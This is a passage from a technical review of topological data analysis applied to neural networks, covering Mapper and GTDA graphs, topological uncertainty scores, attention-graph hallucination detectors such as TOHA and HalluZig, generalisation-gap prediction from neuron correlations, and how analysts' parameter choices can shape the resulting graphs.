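Carlsson's company BluelightAI has extended this work to two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn features that approximate the model's computation across several layers. *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* describes the features as clearer and more abstract than those in other analyses, but calls the evidence for this anecdotal.

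In BluelightAI's *Mapping Concept Evolution* (2026), Fooshee, Carlsson and Carlsson used the features to trace how a concept might develop. They used a topological graph to help choose two to five features that tend to be active together. They then searched earlier layers for the features whose weights would most increase this group's activity, ignoring features that are rarely active.

One group in layer 12 responds to exceptions, the error messages of computer programs. The search traced this group back to layer 11 features for fixing problems, layer 10 features for checking results, and layer 9 features for the severity of medical conditions. Fooshee and colleagues conclude that the model builds the concept of a software exception from these earlier concepts.

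The weights alone don't support that conclusion. A feature influences later layers only when it is active, and the post doesn't show that the features for medical severity are active when the model reads program code. If they aren't, they can't contribute to recognising an exception there. One could check this first, then switch off the medical severity features and see whether the exception features become less active. A search for the highest weights will also always return some features, so it would help to know how often a randomly chosen group of features produces an equally convincing story.

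The topological graph supplies only the starting group of features, because the backward search uses the weights. Any other method for finding features that are active together could have supplied that group.

### From benchmark flaws to model errors

BluelightAI's *Using TDA and Sparse Autoencoders to Evaluate TruthfulQA* (2025) applied feature graphs to TruthfulQA, a test of model accuracy whose questions invite common misconceptions. The company recorded features in four layers of Gemma 2 2B over nearly 40,000 tokens and used the graphs to group the features.

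The groups mostly revealed flaws in the benchmark. Many questions follow a few templates, such as those designed to make a model mix up people who share the first name Donald, Hillary or Elon, so a model that fails on one template can lose many points for a single weakness. Questions about laws also focus heavily on the United States. The analysis doesn't identify a new kind of error in Gemma.

None of these studies examined a large, current chat model. The largest model they analysed has about two billion parameters, and they used GPT-4o only to write explanations. *Explainable Mapper* leaves models such as Llama and GPT to future work because these models process each token using only the text before it, which calls for different sentence variants and prompts. The feature-graph method has already been applied to small models of this type, and it could be tried on much larger ones whose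 weights are public if suitable features were available.

None of the studies confirmed a previously unknown error in a model's predictions. The two best candidates are that BERT may confuse two meanings of "to" in sentences about education, and that RoBERTa-Large's predictions differ from nearly all the true labels in some groups of tweets. Neither study tested its candidate on new texts.

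## Can a graph of the network's internal activity predict its errors and its generalisation?

In the graphs described so far, the nodes stand for inputs, words or learned features. A graph can also represent the network's own activity, with its neurons or the tokens of a text as nodes. Researchers have used such graphs to try to predict the network's errors and how well it generalises.

A graph of the network's internal activity could be used to decide whether to trust a single prediction, or to estimate the generalisation gap, which is how far a model's accuracy falls from its training data to new data. A model that correctly classifies 99 per cent of its training photographs and 85 per cent of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points. The gap describes the whole model, so it doesn't show which new predictions are wrong. A score for each prediction can rank the wrong ones as least trustworthy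 and still not show how many there are.

### Topological uncertainty

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, proposed a score for how unusual a network's activity is, given the class it predicts. The calculation for one input has five steps:

1. For each pair of successive layers, draw an edge from every unit i in the first layer to every unit j in the second. The weight of the edge is |W(i, j) · x(i)|, where x(i) is the activity of unit i and W(i, j) is the strength of the connection.
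2. Find the maximum spanning tree. This is the set of edges with the largest total weight that connects all the units without forming a loop.
3. Sort the tree's N edge weights from largest to smallest.
4. Compare this list with the average list w̄ for training inputs that the network puts in the same class. The distance is √((1/N) Σ(wₖ − w̄ₖ)²).
5. Average the distances over the layers.

The tree comes from persistent homology. If one adds the edges from strongest to weakest, the tree contains exactly the edges that join two separate components. The score ignores loops.

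Suppose units a and b feed into units c and d. The connections a–c and b–d have strength 2, and a–d and b–c have strength 1. On a typical training input of the predicted class, a has activity 3 and b has activity 1, so the edge weights are 6 for a–c, 3 for a–d, 2 for b–d and 1 for b–c. The tree keeps the first three, so its list is (6, 3, 2). On a new input, a and b both have activity 1, and the list is (2, 2, 1). The differences are 4, 1 and 1, so the distance is √(18/3), or about 2.4.

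The sorted list leaves out which connections were active. An input for which a has activity 1 and b has activity 3 also produces the list (6, 3, 2), but from different connections. If the network puts this input in the same class, its distance is 0, although its activity is quite different from that of the typical input.

Lacombe and colleagues mostly tested whether the score can detect inputs from a different source. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it other kinds of images. The table shows the AUC for telling these apart from CIFAR-10 images.

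| Other images | Topological uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Clothing | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| House numbers | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Topological uncertainty did better every time. However, an AUC far below 0.5 means that the model was usually more confident about the foreign images than about images from its own dataset. Reversing the ranking would give model uncertainty an AUC of 0.72 on house numbers and 0.67 on textures, better than topological uncertainty. The effect is even stronger for a network trained on graphs of molecules. Topological uncertainty distinguished real molecules from random graphs with an AUC of 0.998, while model uncertainty had an AUC of 0.017, which becomes 0.983 when reversed. The network's output therefore contained nearly as much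 information, but the topological score is still more useful because an analyst wouldn't know in advance that the ranking needs reversing.

Another test comes closer to detecting wrong predictions. Lacombe and colleagues flipped more and more pixels in 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The network's accuracy fell and topological uncertainty rose, but the network's confidence stayed close to 1. When they blurred the images instead, both confidence and topological uncertainty reflected the drop in accuracy. These results are for whole batches, and they don't report how well topological uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above right ones on ordinary test images, which most failure-detection benchmarks measure.

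They also used the score to choose among 45 networks, each trained to distinguish two of the ten digits. When they scored the networks on 200 unlabelled images of two digits, the five with the lowest scores were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. They estimated that a perfectly reliable score would give a difference of about 50 points.

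All these comparisons use confidence as the only baseline. A more demanding baseline would be the distance between an input's activity and the average activity for its predicted class. This baseline would use the same training data and layers but no spanning tree, so comparing the tree method with it would show what the tree contributes.

### How an answer attaches to its source

Work on language models has mostly used graphs whose nodes are tokens. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information each of those tokens contributes.

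*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to check whether a text supplied with a question supports the model's answer. Its method, TOHA, defines the distance between two tokens as one minus the attention weight between them. It sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The score is that total length divided by the number of answer tokens.

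For example, suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.9 to a word in the source, so it attaches at a distance of 0.1. The second gives a weight of 0.3 to a source word and 0.6 to the first answer token, so it attaches through the first token at a distance of 0.4. The total is 0.5, and the score is 0.25. A high score means the answer depends only weakly on the source.

TOHA calculates this score for every head on a small set of labelled answers, 100 in the main experiments. It keeps up to ten heads whose scores differ most between supported and unsupported answers, and averages their scores.

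The table shows the AUC for detecting unsupported answers from two of the five models tested. Maximum entropy is a score based on how uncertain the model is about each token. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the question again, here 20 times, and checks whether the answers agree.

| Model and task | TOHA | Maximum entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
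| Mistral-7B, news summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B, questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B, very short summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoQA | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSum | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

TOHA works well on short factual answers but poorly on summaries, where a few unsupported words barely change the average. It ran about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT did when SelfCheckGPT generated a single extra answer.

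TOHA's lead may not carry over to newer models. On the three tasks that all five models share, it beat the 20-answer version of SelfCheckGPT in seven of nine comparisons with Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. With the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it won two of six. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Bazarova and colleagues note that the useful heads may vary between architectures.

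The good results depend on how the answer attaches to the prompt, not on topology in general. When Bazarova and colleagues replaced the score with the length of an ordinary minimum spanning tree over all the tokens, the AUC was between 0.37 and 0.75 on four combinations of model and task, compared with 0.65 to 0.90 for the original score.

An even simpler score might capture this. It subtracts each answer token's largest attention weight on any earlier token from one, then averages the results. In the example above, this gives (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, the same as TOHA. The two scores differ only if an answer token has a shorter edge to a later token than to any earlier one. Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA clearly beat several other attention statistics in most cases, but they did not include this average in the comparison.

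Many of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current pattern of tokens, so the score may partly measure whether the answer repeats the source's wording. If so, it could flag a correct paraphrase. TOHA would also pass an answer that repeats a false statement from the source, because it checks only whether the source supports the answer.

### Following loops from layer to layer

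*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) tries to detect false statements from how attention changes between layers. For each layer, it averages the attention weights over all heads and keeps the strongest 10 per cent as edges between tokens. It then records the layers in which each loop of edges appears and disappears. Dey also co-invented GTDA.

Ordinary persistent homology can't do this because it only adds edges, and an edge in one layer may be missing from the next. Zigzag persistence places the union of the two layers' graphs between them, so it first adds the new layer's edges and then removes those the new layer lacks. HalluZig discards short-lived loops, turns the lifetimes of the rest into a small image, and trains a random forest on these images to recognise false or unsupported text.

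Samaga and colleagues expected true statements to produce lasting loops and false statements to produce many short-lived ones. A method that analysed each layer separately did worse, which supports the idea that changes between layers matter.

Their main results are the best of several runs with different random seeds. The appendix gives the average of five runs, which is a better guide to what a user can expect. The table shows the AUC, and its last column gives the best result from simpler attention statistics. These include LapEigvals, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes as modelling attention with spectral features.

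| Dataset and model | Best run | Average of five runs | Best simpler statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

HalluZig remains clearly ahead on FAVA, a set of passages that people checked for errors. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, its average run does worse than the simpler statistics for both models.

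The TruthfulQA results are less certain than they look. GPT-4o-mini sorted the 817 answers into categories, with 711 in the largest and 91 in the second largest. A test set with a fifth of the answers would contain only about 18 from the second category, so a few answers can change the AUC noticeably.

Samaga and colleagues also trained the random forest on one model's attention and tested it on another's. It beat the simple attention score by 3 per cent when trained on Vicuna-7B and tested on Llama-3-8B, and by 7 per cent in the other direction. This is encouraging, but Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so the test doesn't show that the loops look the same in an unrelated architecture.

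### Estimating test accuracy from neuron correlations

The best-known method for predicting the generalisation gap comes from Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*. They run the training images through a network and calculate how strongly the activities of each pair of neurons correlate. In an image classifier, they treat the average output of each filter, a small pattern detector, as one neuron. They then link neurons in order of correlation, strongest first, whether or not the network connects them.

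Loops appear as the number of links grows, and they close when links across the middle fill them with triangles. Suppose the distance between two neurons is one minus their correlation, and four neurons form a square in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 and opposite corners 0.5. A loop appears at distance 0.2, when the sides form, and closes at distance 0.5, when the diagonals form. Its life is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and its midlife is (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35.

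Corneanu and colleagues average these two numbers over all loops, which gives λ for life and μ for midlife. They predict the gap with a linear formula:

gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃.

Subtracting the predicted gap from the training accuracy gives an estimate of the test accuracy. Networks with larger gaps tended to have shorter-lived loops that formed at greater distances. The average correlation with the gap was −0.76 for life and 0.82 for midlife.

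The method needs no test set for the network being assessed, but its three coefficients come from other trained networks whose test accuracy is already known. Corneanu and colleagues tested the method on object recognition, using six architectures and four datasets. They also tested it on recognising facial movements and on labelling every pixel of an image.

When they predicted one training run from the others, the estimates were off by an average of 8.5 percentage points for objects, 5.5 for faces and 4.6 for pixel labels. For classification accuracy, a labelled test set gives better estimates, though they call the two methods equally accurate. An estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled images is off by only about 4 points on average, even in the worst case, when the true accuracy is 50 per cent.

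Corneanu and colleagues also tested the formula on datasets not used to fit it, since people would want a label-free estimate for new datasets. For faces, the average error stayed at about 5 points. For object recognition, it rose to about 10.5 points across 16 combinations of network and dataset, with errors of around 22 points for two of them. They report no such test for pixel labels.

### Simpler statistics and new architectures

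Corneanu and colleagues fit a separate line for each architecture in their plots and report no test of predicting one architecture's gap from the others. Someone with a new architecture would therefore have to train it on several datasets with known test results before using the formula.

They also don't compare it with simpler predictors. They cite earlier methods based on the size of the weights and on margins, which measure how far the training examples lie from the boundary between classes, but they don't test either. A formula that used only the number of training images and the number of classes would also be a useful baseline. It might do well on these networks, because they varied the gap partly by training on 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the data, and networks trained on less data usually have larger gaps.

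Some evidence suggests that a topological measure can act as a proxy for a simpler statistic. Neural persistence, introduced in 2019, uses the same kind of spanning tree as topological uncertainty, but builds it from the connection strengths alone, without an input. Girrbach and colleagues examined its "caveats" in 2023, and *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* summarises their result as a connection between neural persistence and the variance of the weights. If the variance carries most of the same information, it is the better choice because it is much easier to compute and explain.

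A later paper, *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021), treats the network as a weighted graph and measures how much its barcode changes from one training step to the next. The aim is to monitor training and eventually to estimate generalisation without held-out data. But lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also makes the weights change less. It would be useful to test whether the barcodes predict accuracy better than the size of the weight changes does.

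### Predicting perplexity without counting loops

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower values mean better predictions. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens. If the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) predict a language model's perplexity on a text from the correlations between the model's neurons. They record the activity of all neurons in one layer over 256 to 1,024 tokens and compute the correlation between every pair. They then train a linear model or a small neural network to predict perplexity from all the correlations, using about 10,000 texts per language model and holding out a fifth for testing.

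On GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlations explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in perplexity, while the neurons' activities explained 39 to 43 per cent. The method also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Even with only the strongest 1 per cent of the links, the correlations did better than the activities.

This method uses the plain correlations that Corneanu and colleagues take only as their starting point, and despite the paper's title, it counts no loops or components. Su, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning Beyond Persistent Homology* that persistent homology often overlooks changes in shape that neither create nor remove a topological feature, so the plain correlations may well contain information that a summary of loops would lose. The two studies don't show which approach is better for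 a given purpose, because they predict different things. An easy test would be to add λ and μ to the plain correlations, or to replace the correlations with them.

The comparison between correlations and activities is uneven. GPT-2 has 768 neurons per layer, which gives 768 activities but about 295,000 pairs to correlate. Correlations also describe how activity varies over the text, which a single value per neuron can't do. Text length may also favour correlations, because they are noisier over fewer tokens and a model usually predicts later tokens better, when it has more context. Repeating the test with texts of equal length would rule this out.

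To test whether the correlations affect the models' performance, Zheng and colleagues switched off 1 per cent of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1 per cent when they chose the neurons at random and by 45 to 70 per cent when they chose those with the strongest correlations to others. This shows that the strongly correlated neurons are important, but not that the correlations themselves are, because switching off a neuron also removes everything else it contributes.

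Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, not whether it is true, so a true sentence full of rare names can have a higher perplexity than a popular misconception. Perplexity is also available directly from the model's output probabilities, so predicting it has little practical value in itself.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also tried to distinguish true answers from false ones. They paired the TruthfulQA questions with prepared answers, which gave 5,918 examples. Methods based on correlations were up to 9.7 percentage points more accurate than methods based on activities. The models only read these answers, so the result concerns false text in general and not a model's own mistakes. Each question also appears with several answers, so the test may be too easy if answers to the same question are in both the training and test data.

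### Generalisation and graphs of data points

Mapper and GTDA graphs that include labelled test points can show where accuracy is low, as in the groups of ImageNet photographs on which one classifier did worse than another. They don't produce a formula for the generalisation gap.

The accuracy within each group allows a limited forecast of overall accuracy when the mix of photographs changes. Suppose 90 per cent of the test photographs belong to groups with 95 per cent accuracy, and the other 10 per cent show animals in snow, where accuracy is 60 per cent. The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent. If half of the photographs in actual use show snow, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, and that the analyst measured it on photographs not used to find the groups.

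The graph's error estimates can't be extended to photographs unlike any in the sample. If the model has never processed a picture taken at night, the graph has no node for such pictures and no accuracy figure for them. A night picture added to the nearest-neighbour graph would still be linked to its nearest neighbours, however distant, and would take on the estimated error of their group. A large distance to its neighbours could serve as a warning, but measuring the model's accuracy on night pictures would require labelled examples.

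## How far does the result depend on the analyst's choices?

In the eight-point circle example, raising the clustering distance from 1 to 1.5 turned Mapper's loop into a chain of three nodes. The loop appears at any clustering distance between about 0.77 and 1.41. At smaller distances, no two points cluster together and the graph splits into eight disconnected pieces. We can tell that the loop is correct because we can see the circle, but an analyst has to choose the settings without seeing the shape of a classifier's embeddings.

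### Any graph from the same data

Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Any Graph Is a Mapper Graph*, proved how far this freedom goes. Take any graph, and count its edges and its isolated nodes, which have no edges. If a dataset has at least as many points as these two numbers combined, there is a lens and a set of bins for which Mapper outputs exactly that graph. The construction is short:

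1. Assign every data point to an edge or an isolated node of the desired graph, so that each gets at least one point. This assignment is the lens.
2. Make one bin for each node. It contains the points on all edges that touch the node, or the node's own points if it is isolated.
3. Treat each bin as a single cluster.

Two bins then share a data point exactly when an edge joins their nodes, so Mapper draws the desired edges and no others.

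For example, the eight points on the circle can produce a star with a centre and three arms. The analyst could put E, NE and N on the first edge, NW, W and SW on the second, and S and SE on the third. The centre's bin would then contain all eight points, and the arms' bins would contain three, three and two. Each arm's bin overlaps with the centre's but not with the other arms', so each arm connects only to the centre.

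Alvarado and colleagues admit that this lens is contrived, since its values are the edges of a graph. Their second version uses a more ordinary lens, which gives each point three numbers, and its bins are convex regions of three-dimensional space. This version relies on a 1967 result that such regions can overlap in the pattern of any graph. Alvarado and colleagues know of no software that computes the regions.

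Large datasets easily have enough points for the theorem to apply. GTDA's comparison of AlexNet and ResNet covers 1.33 million images, and its network has fewer than 60,000 edges. With suitable settings, Mapper could turn those images into any other graph of that size. The theorem doesn't cover GTDA itself, whose splitting rule gives the analyst less control over the bins.

The construction works only if the analyst chooses the lens and bins after choosing the graph. If the analyst fixes the lens, bins and clustering method in advance, the data determine the graph, and it may contradict what the analyst expected. The theorem shows that the shape of a graph is weak evidence unless readers know how the analyst chose the settings. It doesn't show how many different graphs an analyst could produce by using a class probability as the lens and varying only the number of bins and their overlap.

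Readers often can't tell how far a result depends on the analyst's choices, because some studies don't report them. In a table of about 70 Mapper studies, Madukpe and colleagues list no lens for roughly a third. The share of studies that fail to report a lens is probably lower, because some are theoretical and the table omits the lenses described in the original Mapper paper.

### Measuring instability

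In *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms* (2019), Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues measure how much a Mapper graph changes when the sample changes but the settings do not. For each data point, they record which clusters contain it. To compare two graphs with the same bins, they rename the clusters within each bin so that the records match for as many points as possible. The distance between the graphs is the share of points whose records still differ. Instability is the expected distance between the graphs of two independent samples of the same size.

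An analyst usually has only one sample, so the method estimates instability from parts of it:

1. Split the data into k equal parts.
2. Leave out one part at a time and run Mapper on the rest, which gives k graphs.
3. Compare each pair of graphs on the points they share, and average the distances.

On the circle, each part can be a single point. With a clustering distance of 1, leaving out N separates NE from NW, so the upper cluster of the middle bin splits. The instability, which is the average distance over all 28 pairs of graphs, is about 0.10. With a clustering distance of 1.5, no cluster splits whichever point is left out, and the instability is 0. The chain produced at 1.5 is therefore more stable than the loop produced at 1, although the points lie on a circle. With many more points, leaving out a few wouldn't split the clusters, and the loop would be stable too.

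Belchí and colleagues tested the measure on 5,000 noisy points from two circles, one inside the other. As they increased the clustering distance, instability first fell because small spurious components disappeared. It then jumped three times as the graph's structure changed: above 0.1, where the inner circle began to lose detail; at about 0.32, where the inner circle vanished from the graph; and at about 0.45, where the two circles started to merge.

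They suggest looking for a reliable graph at settings where instability has a local minimum, but advise examining the whole range of settings. This matters because a minimum between 0.32 and 0.45 would belong to a graph without the inner circle. They also suggest that if a graph becomes much more complex while its instability rises only a little, the added structure is probably in the data.

The measure would need some changes to work with GTDA. It compares clusters within fixed bins, but GTDA recalculates its ranges for each group of data points, so two samples can produce different ranges.

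### Stable but wrong

Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, evaluate Mapper graphs in three ways:

- **Stability** is how little the graph changes when the settings or the sample change.
- **Cluster quality** is how compact and well separated the clusters are.
- **Topological preservation** is whether the graph has the right number of components and loops.

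They also distinguish two kinds of failure. A volatile graph changes unpredictably, for example from one loop to 26 when the number of bins changes. A biased graph is wrong in the same way each time, so repeating the analysis won't expose the error.

The number of loops in a graph equals its edges minus its nodes plus its components. The circle's graph has four nodes, four edges and one component, so it has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 loop. The next table shows the number of loops for a Swiss roll with a hole cut into the sheet. With height as the lens, the correct number is one. F-Mapper is a variant of Mapper whose bins have soft boundaries.

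| Bins | Mapper | F-Mapper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

More bins did not give a more accurate picture. F-Mapper produced fewer false loops, but partly because it broke the data into many separate components (39 with 28 bins).

Ball Mapper, which covers the data with balls instead of using a lens, can fail by giving stable but wrong results. Over 50 random resamples of the Swiss roll, its number of loops varied by only 8.8 per cent of the average, compared with 14.9 per cent for Mapper and 37.1 per cent for F-Mapper. But its graphs contained hundreds of loops, because the balls overlap densely and the formula counts three balls that all overlap in one place as a loop. Loops in a Ball Mapper graph, such as the graph of language-model features described earlier, are therefore not evidence of loops in the data.

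Combining many runs doesn't solve the problem either. Ensemble Mapper selects the ten runs with the best clusters and merges them into a consensus graph. On the Swiss roll, this graph kept the data in one piece, whereas a single run with many bins split it into nine, but the graph had about 27 loops. On a noisy circle, the consensus graph had more than 40 loops.

A high score for cluster quality can also be misleading. On a continuous sheet, which has no separate clusters, it may mean that Mapper has broken the sheet apart. In another test on the Swiss roll, the most stable settings produced a graph that preserved neither the topology nor the shape of the data. Sen and colleagues conclude that the three criteria often conflict and that no variant is best on all of them. They tested only two artificial shapes and one set of handwritten digits, and caution that the patterns may not hold elsewhere.

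False loops don't seem to be GTDA's main problem. By the same formula, the network that Liu and colleagues built to compare AlexNet and ResNet has only 37 loops across 3,395 components. It is almost entirely a collection of trees, and its information lies in which data points share a component and where the branches meet. The settings that matter most are therefore those that split or join groups. But nobody knows the correct number of components for a classifier's predictions, so analysts can't check the third criterion there as they can on a Swiss roll.

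### What theory guarantees

Theory describes conditions under which Mapper approaches the right graph, if that is taken to be the Reeb graph of the chosen lens. As Sen and colleagues explain, Carrière and Oudot showed that Mapper with a single lens on a continuous space produces a coarse version of the Reeb graph. It can lose features that are small compared with the bins, but it doesn't add false ones. With Michel, they then showed that Mapper graphs of finite samples also approach the Reeb graph if the bins narrow at a suitable rate as the sample grows. The many false loops on the Swiss roll are possible because the bins were too narrow for the number of points.

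Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein bound between Reeb and Mapper graphs*, also take into account how many data points belong to each part of the graph. Roughly speaking, their distance between two graphs is how far one would have to move the data, on average, to turn one graph into the other. Their result assumes that:

- the data are a random sample from a smooth, closed surface, which may have many dimensions;
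- the lens is a Morse function, meaning a smooth function with isolated peaks, pits and saddles and no flat regions;
- the clusters in each bin match the connected pieces of the surface there;
- the width of the bins suits the size of the sample.

For n data points on a surface with d dimensions, the expected distance between the Mapper graph and the Reeb graph is then at most of order n^(−1/(2d)), apart from a very small correction to the exponent. Halving this bound takes about 2^(2d) times as many data points, which is 16 times as many for two dimensions and about a million times as many for ten. The true distance may shrink faster, but the bound guarantees little for embeddings that vary in many directions.

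Classifiers also fit the assumptions poorly. A network with ReLU units has kinks in its output, so its class probabilities aren't smooth. A confident classifier's probabilities are nearly flat because most of them are close to 0 or 1. The bound also covers only one lens, but a classifier supplies one per class. Liu and colleagues present the Reeb network as an approximation of a Reeb space, but they don't prove that it converges to one.

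Carrière, Michel and Oudot used the theory for Mapper to choose settings and to judge which features of a graph are reliable. Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend this technique to GTDA.

### How GTDA responds to its settings

Liu and colleagues consider the most important settings to be the group size K at which splitting stops and the overlap r between the two halves of a range. They varied both on the Amazon data. With the overlap at 1 per cent, the networks looked similar for K between 100 and 200. With K at 100, the networks still showed routers mixed with networking products, and data storage mixed with computer components, for overlaps between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Larger values of either setting mixed other classes together. A large K also oversimplified small classes such as "Routers" and "Webcams".

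This check is modest because Liu and colleagues changed one setting at a time, on one dataset, and judged the networks by eye. The paper's rule of thumb gives a K of 27 for these data, which is far below the range in which they describe the results as stable. They also don't report how the AUC for detecting errors changes with the settings, although that would be easy to calculate and wouldn't depend on visual judgment.

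The settings differ considerably between their experiments:

| Dataset | K | Overlap | Smoothing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 20 | 10% | 5 |
| Amazon products | 100 | 1% | 5 |
| Imagenette | 25 | 1% | 10 |
| ImageNet comparisons | 25 | 1% | 10 |
| Chest X-rays | 50 | 0.5% | 10 |

Different datasets may well need different settings, but the way Liu and colleagues tune them is a concern. They reduce K and the overlap when a component is too large to draw or when different classes are clearly mixed, but mixed classes are also what the method is supposed to find. An analyst who stops early may therefore report that two classes overlap when further tuning might have separated them. Tuning only for component size would avoid this problem, because the settings would not be chosen based on the result.

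### Choices made before GTDA runs

Other choices come earlier or affect how people read the result:

- **Embedding layer.** A layer other than the last convolutional one could give each photograph different neighbours.
- **Reduction to 128 dimensions.** After whitening, the last directions influence the choice of neighbours as much as the first ones do, even if they contain mostly noise.
- **Number of neighbours.** More than five links per photograph would keep more groups together.
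- **Smoothing.** More steps spread each prediction further, which can hide a small group of unusual predictions among its neighbours.
- **Drawing algorithm.** The layout doesn't change the network, but it affects what people notice. Two separate components may be next to each other on the page without being related.

The discussion of parameter selection covers none of these choices. The closest check is a repeat of the Amazon analysis with a second graph neural network. The embeddings and predictions both changed but the same overlaps appeared, so the overlaps are less likely to be an accident of one model's embeddings.

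An analyst with three options for each of the first four choices, for K and for the overlap could produce 729 networks from one model and dataset. Many of them may support the same diagnosis, but readers can't tell how many from a paper that shows only one.

### Choosing settings automatically

When Solunke and colleagues designed their tool for comparing explanation methods, practitioners pointed out that two Mapper graphs might differ because of poor settings rather than the explanations. The tool therefore selects the settings automatically, based on how stable the resulting graph is. This removes the temptation to pick the most interesting graph, but the most stable graph can still be wrong, as the chain on the eight-point circle shows.

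*GK-Mapper* (2026) presents a variant that groups the data into overlapping ellipsoidal clusters. It proves that the graph keeps its structure under small enough changes and gives a way to calculate how small they must be. An analyst could report this limit with the graph as a margin of safety. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't show whether the original graph was right.

A third approach adapts the bins to the data. In *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density* (2024), Ruscitti and McInnes describe using Mapper to follow research topics over time, with each paper's submission date as the lens. Researchers submit far more papers in computer science than in number theory. Short time intervals reveal detail in computer science but contain too few number theory papers to cluster, while long intervals hide that detail. Ruscitti and McInnes therefore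 made the bins wider where data are sparse and narrower where they are dense. A bin can have different widths for different topics at the same date. They prove that the graph still approaches the Reeb graph.

Bins that adapt to the density of the data make it less likely that a sparse region splits into separate pieces only because the same bin width was used everywhere. The analyst must still choose the number of bins, their overlap and the number of neighbours used to estimate density. Liu and colleagues had no success with density-adapted versions of Mapper, but their trials predate this version, so it may be worth testing on class probabilities.

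### Safeguards against a misleading graph

Fixing the settings in advance prevents an analyst from choosing a graph because it supports a preferred conclusion, though poor settings will still produce a poor graph. The analyst can avoid guessing by tuning the settings on one part of the data, writing them down, and building the final graph from the other part. If the two parts differ in size, K may need adjusting by a rule that is also fixed beforehand.

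Running the method on shuffled data shows whether it would find a similar pattern by chance. To test a group of suspicious labels, for example, an analyst could shuffle the recorded labels among images with the same predicted class and count how often an equally striking group appears. If the analyst tuned the settings by eye, the control should include the same tuning, because trying many settings makes a chance pattern more likely. The shuffle should also preserve everything except the relationship being tested. Otherwise, passing the test may only confirm something obvious, as in the BRCA1 study.

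Repeated runs show whether a finding depends on one sample, one trained model or one combination of settings. Retraining the model 100 times in the Imagenette study varied the class probabilities, but a fuller test would also vary the images, the layer and the number of neighbours. The analyst could then report how often each pair of data points was in the same component. A group that stays together in 95 per cent of runs deserves more attention than one that appears in 20 per cent. However, repeated runs can't detect a bias that all of them share.

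Held-out labels can show whether the model really fails in a region that the graph picks out. Before building the graph, the analyst hides some of the true labels, then uses the graph to name a region where the model seems to fail, and only then reveals the hidden labels there. Suppose the model is wrong on 8 per cent of all data points, and the region contains 40 points with hidden labels. If the region were like the rest of the data, we would expect about three errors. If there are 16, the model has a problem there, whatever settings the analyst chose. If there are three, the region doesn't matter for accuracy, even if it appears under many different settings.

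Of the four checks, this one is the most useful for finding wrong predictions, because it tests the diagnosis rather than the picture. It is less suited to finding wrong labels, since the hidden labels may contain the same mistakes as the others. To find those mistakes, someone has to relabel a sample independently, as the radiologists did for the chest X-rays.

### Do people diagnose models better with these graphs?

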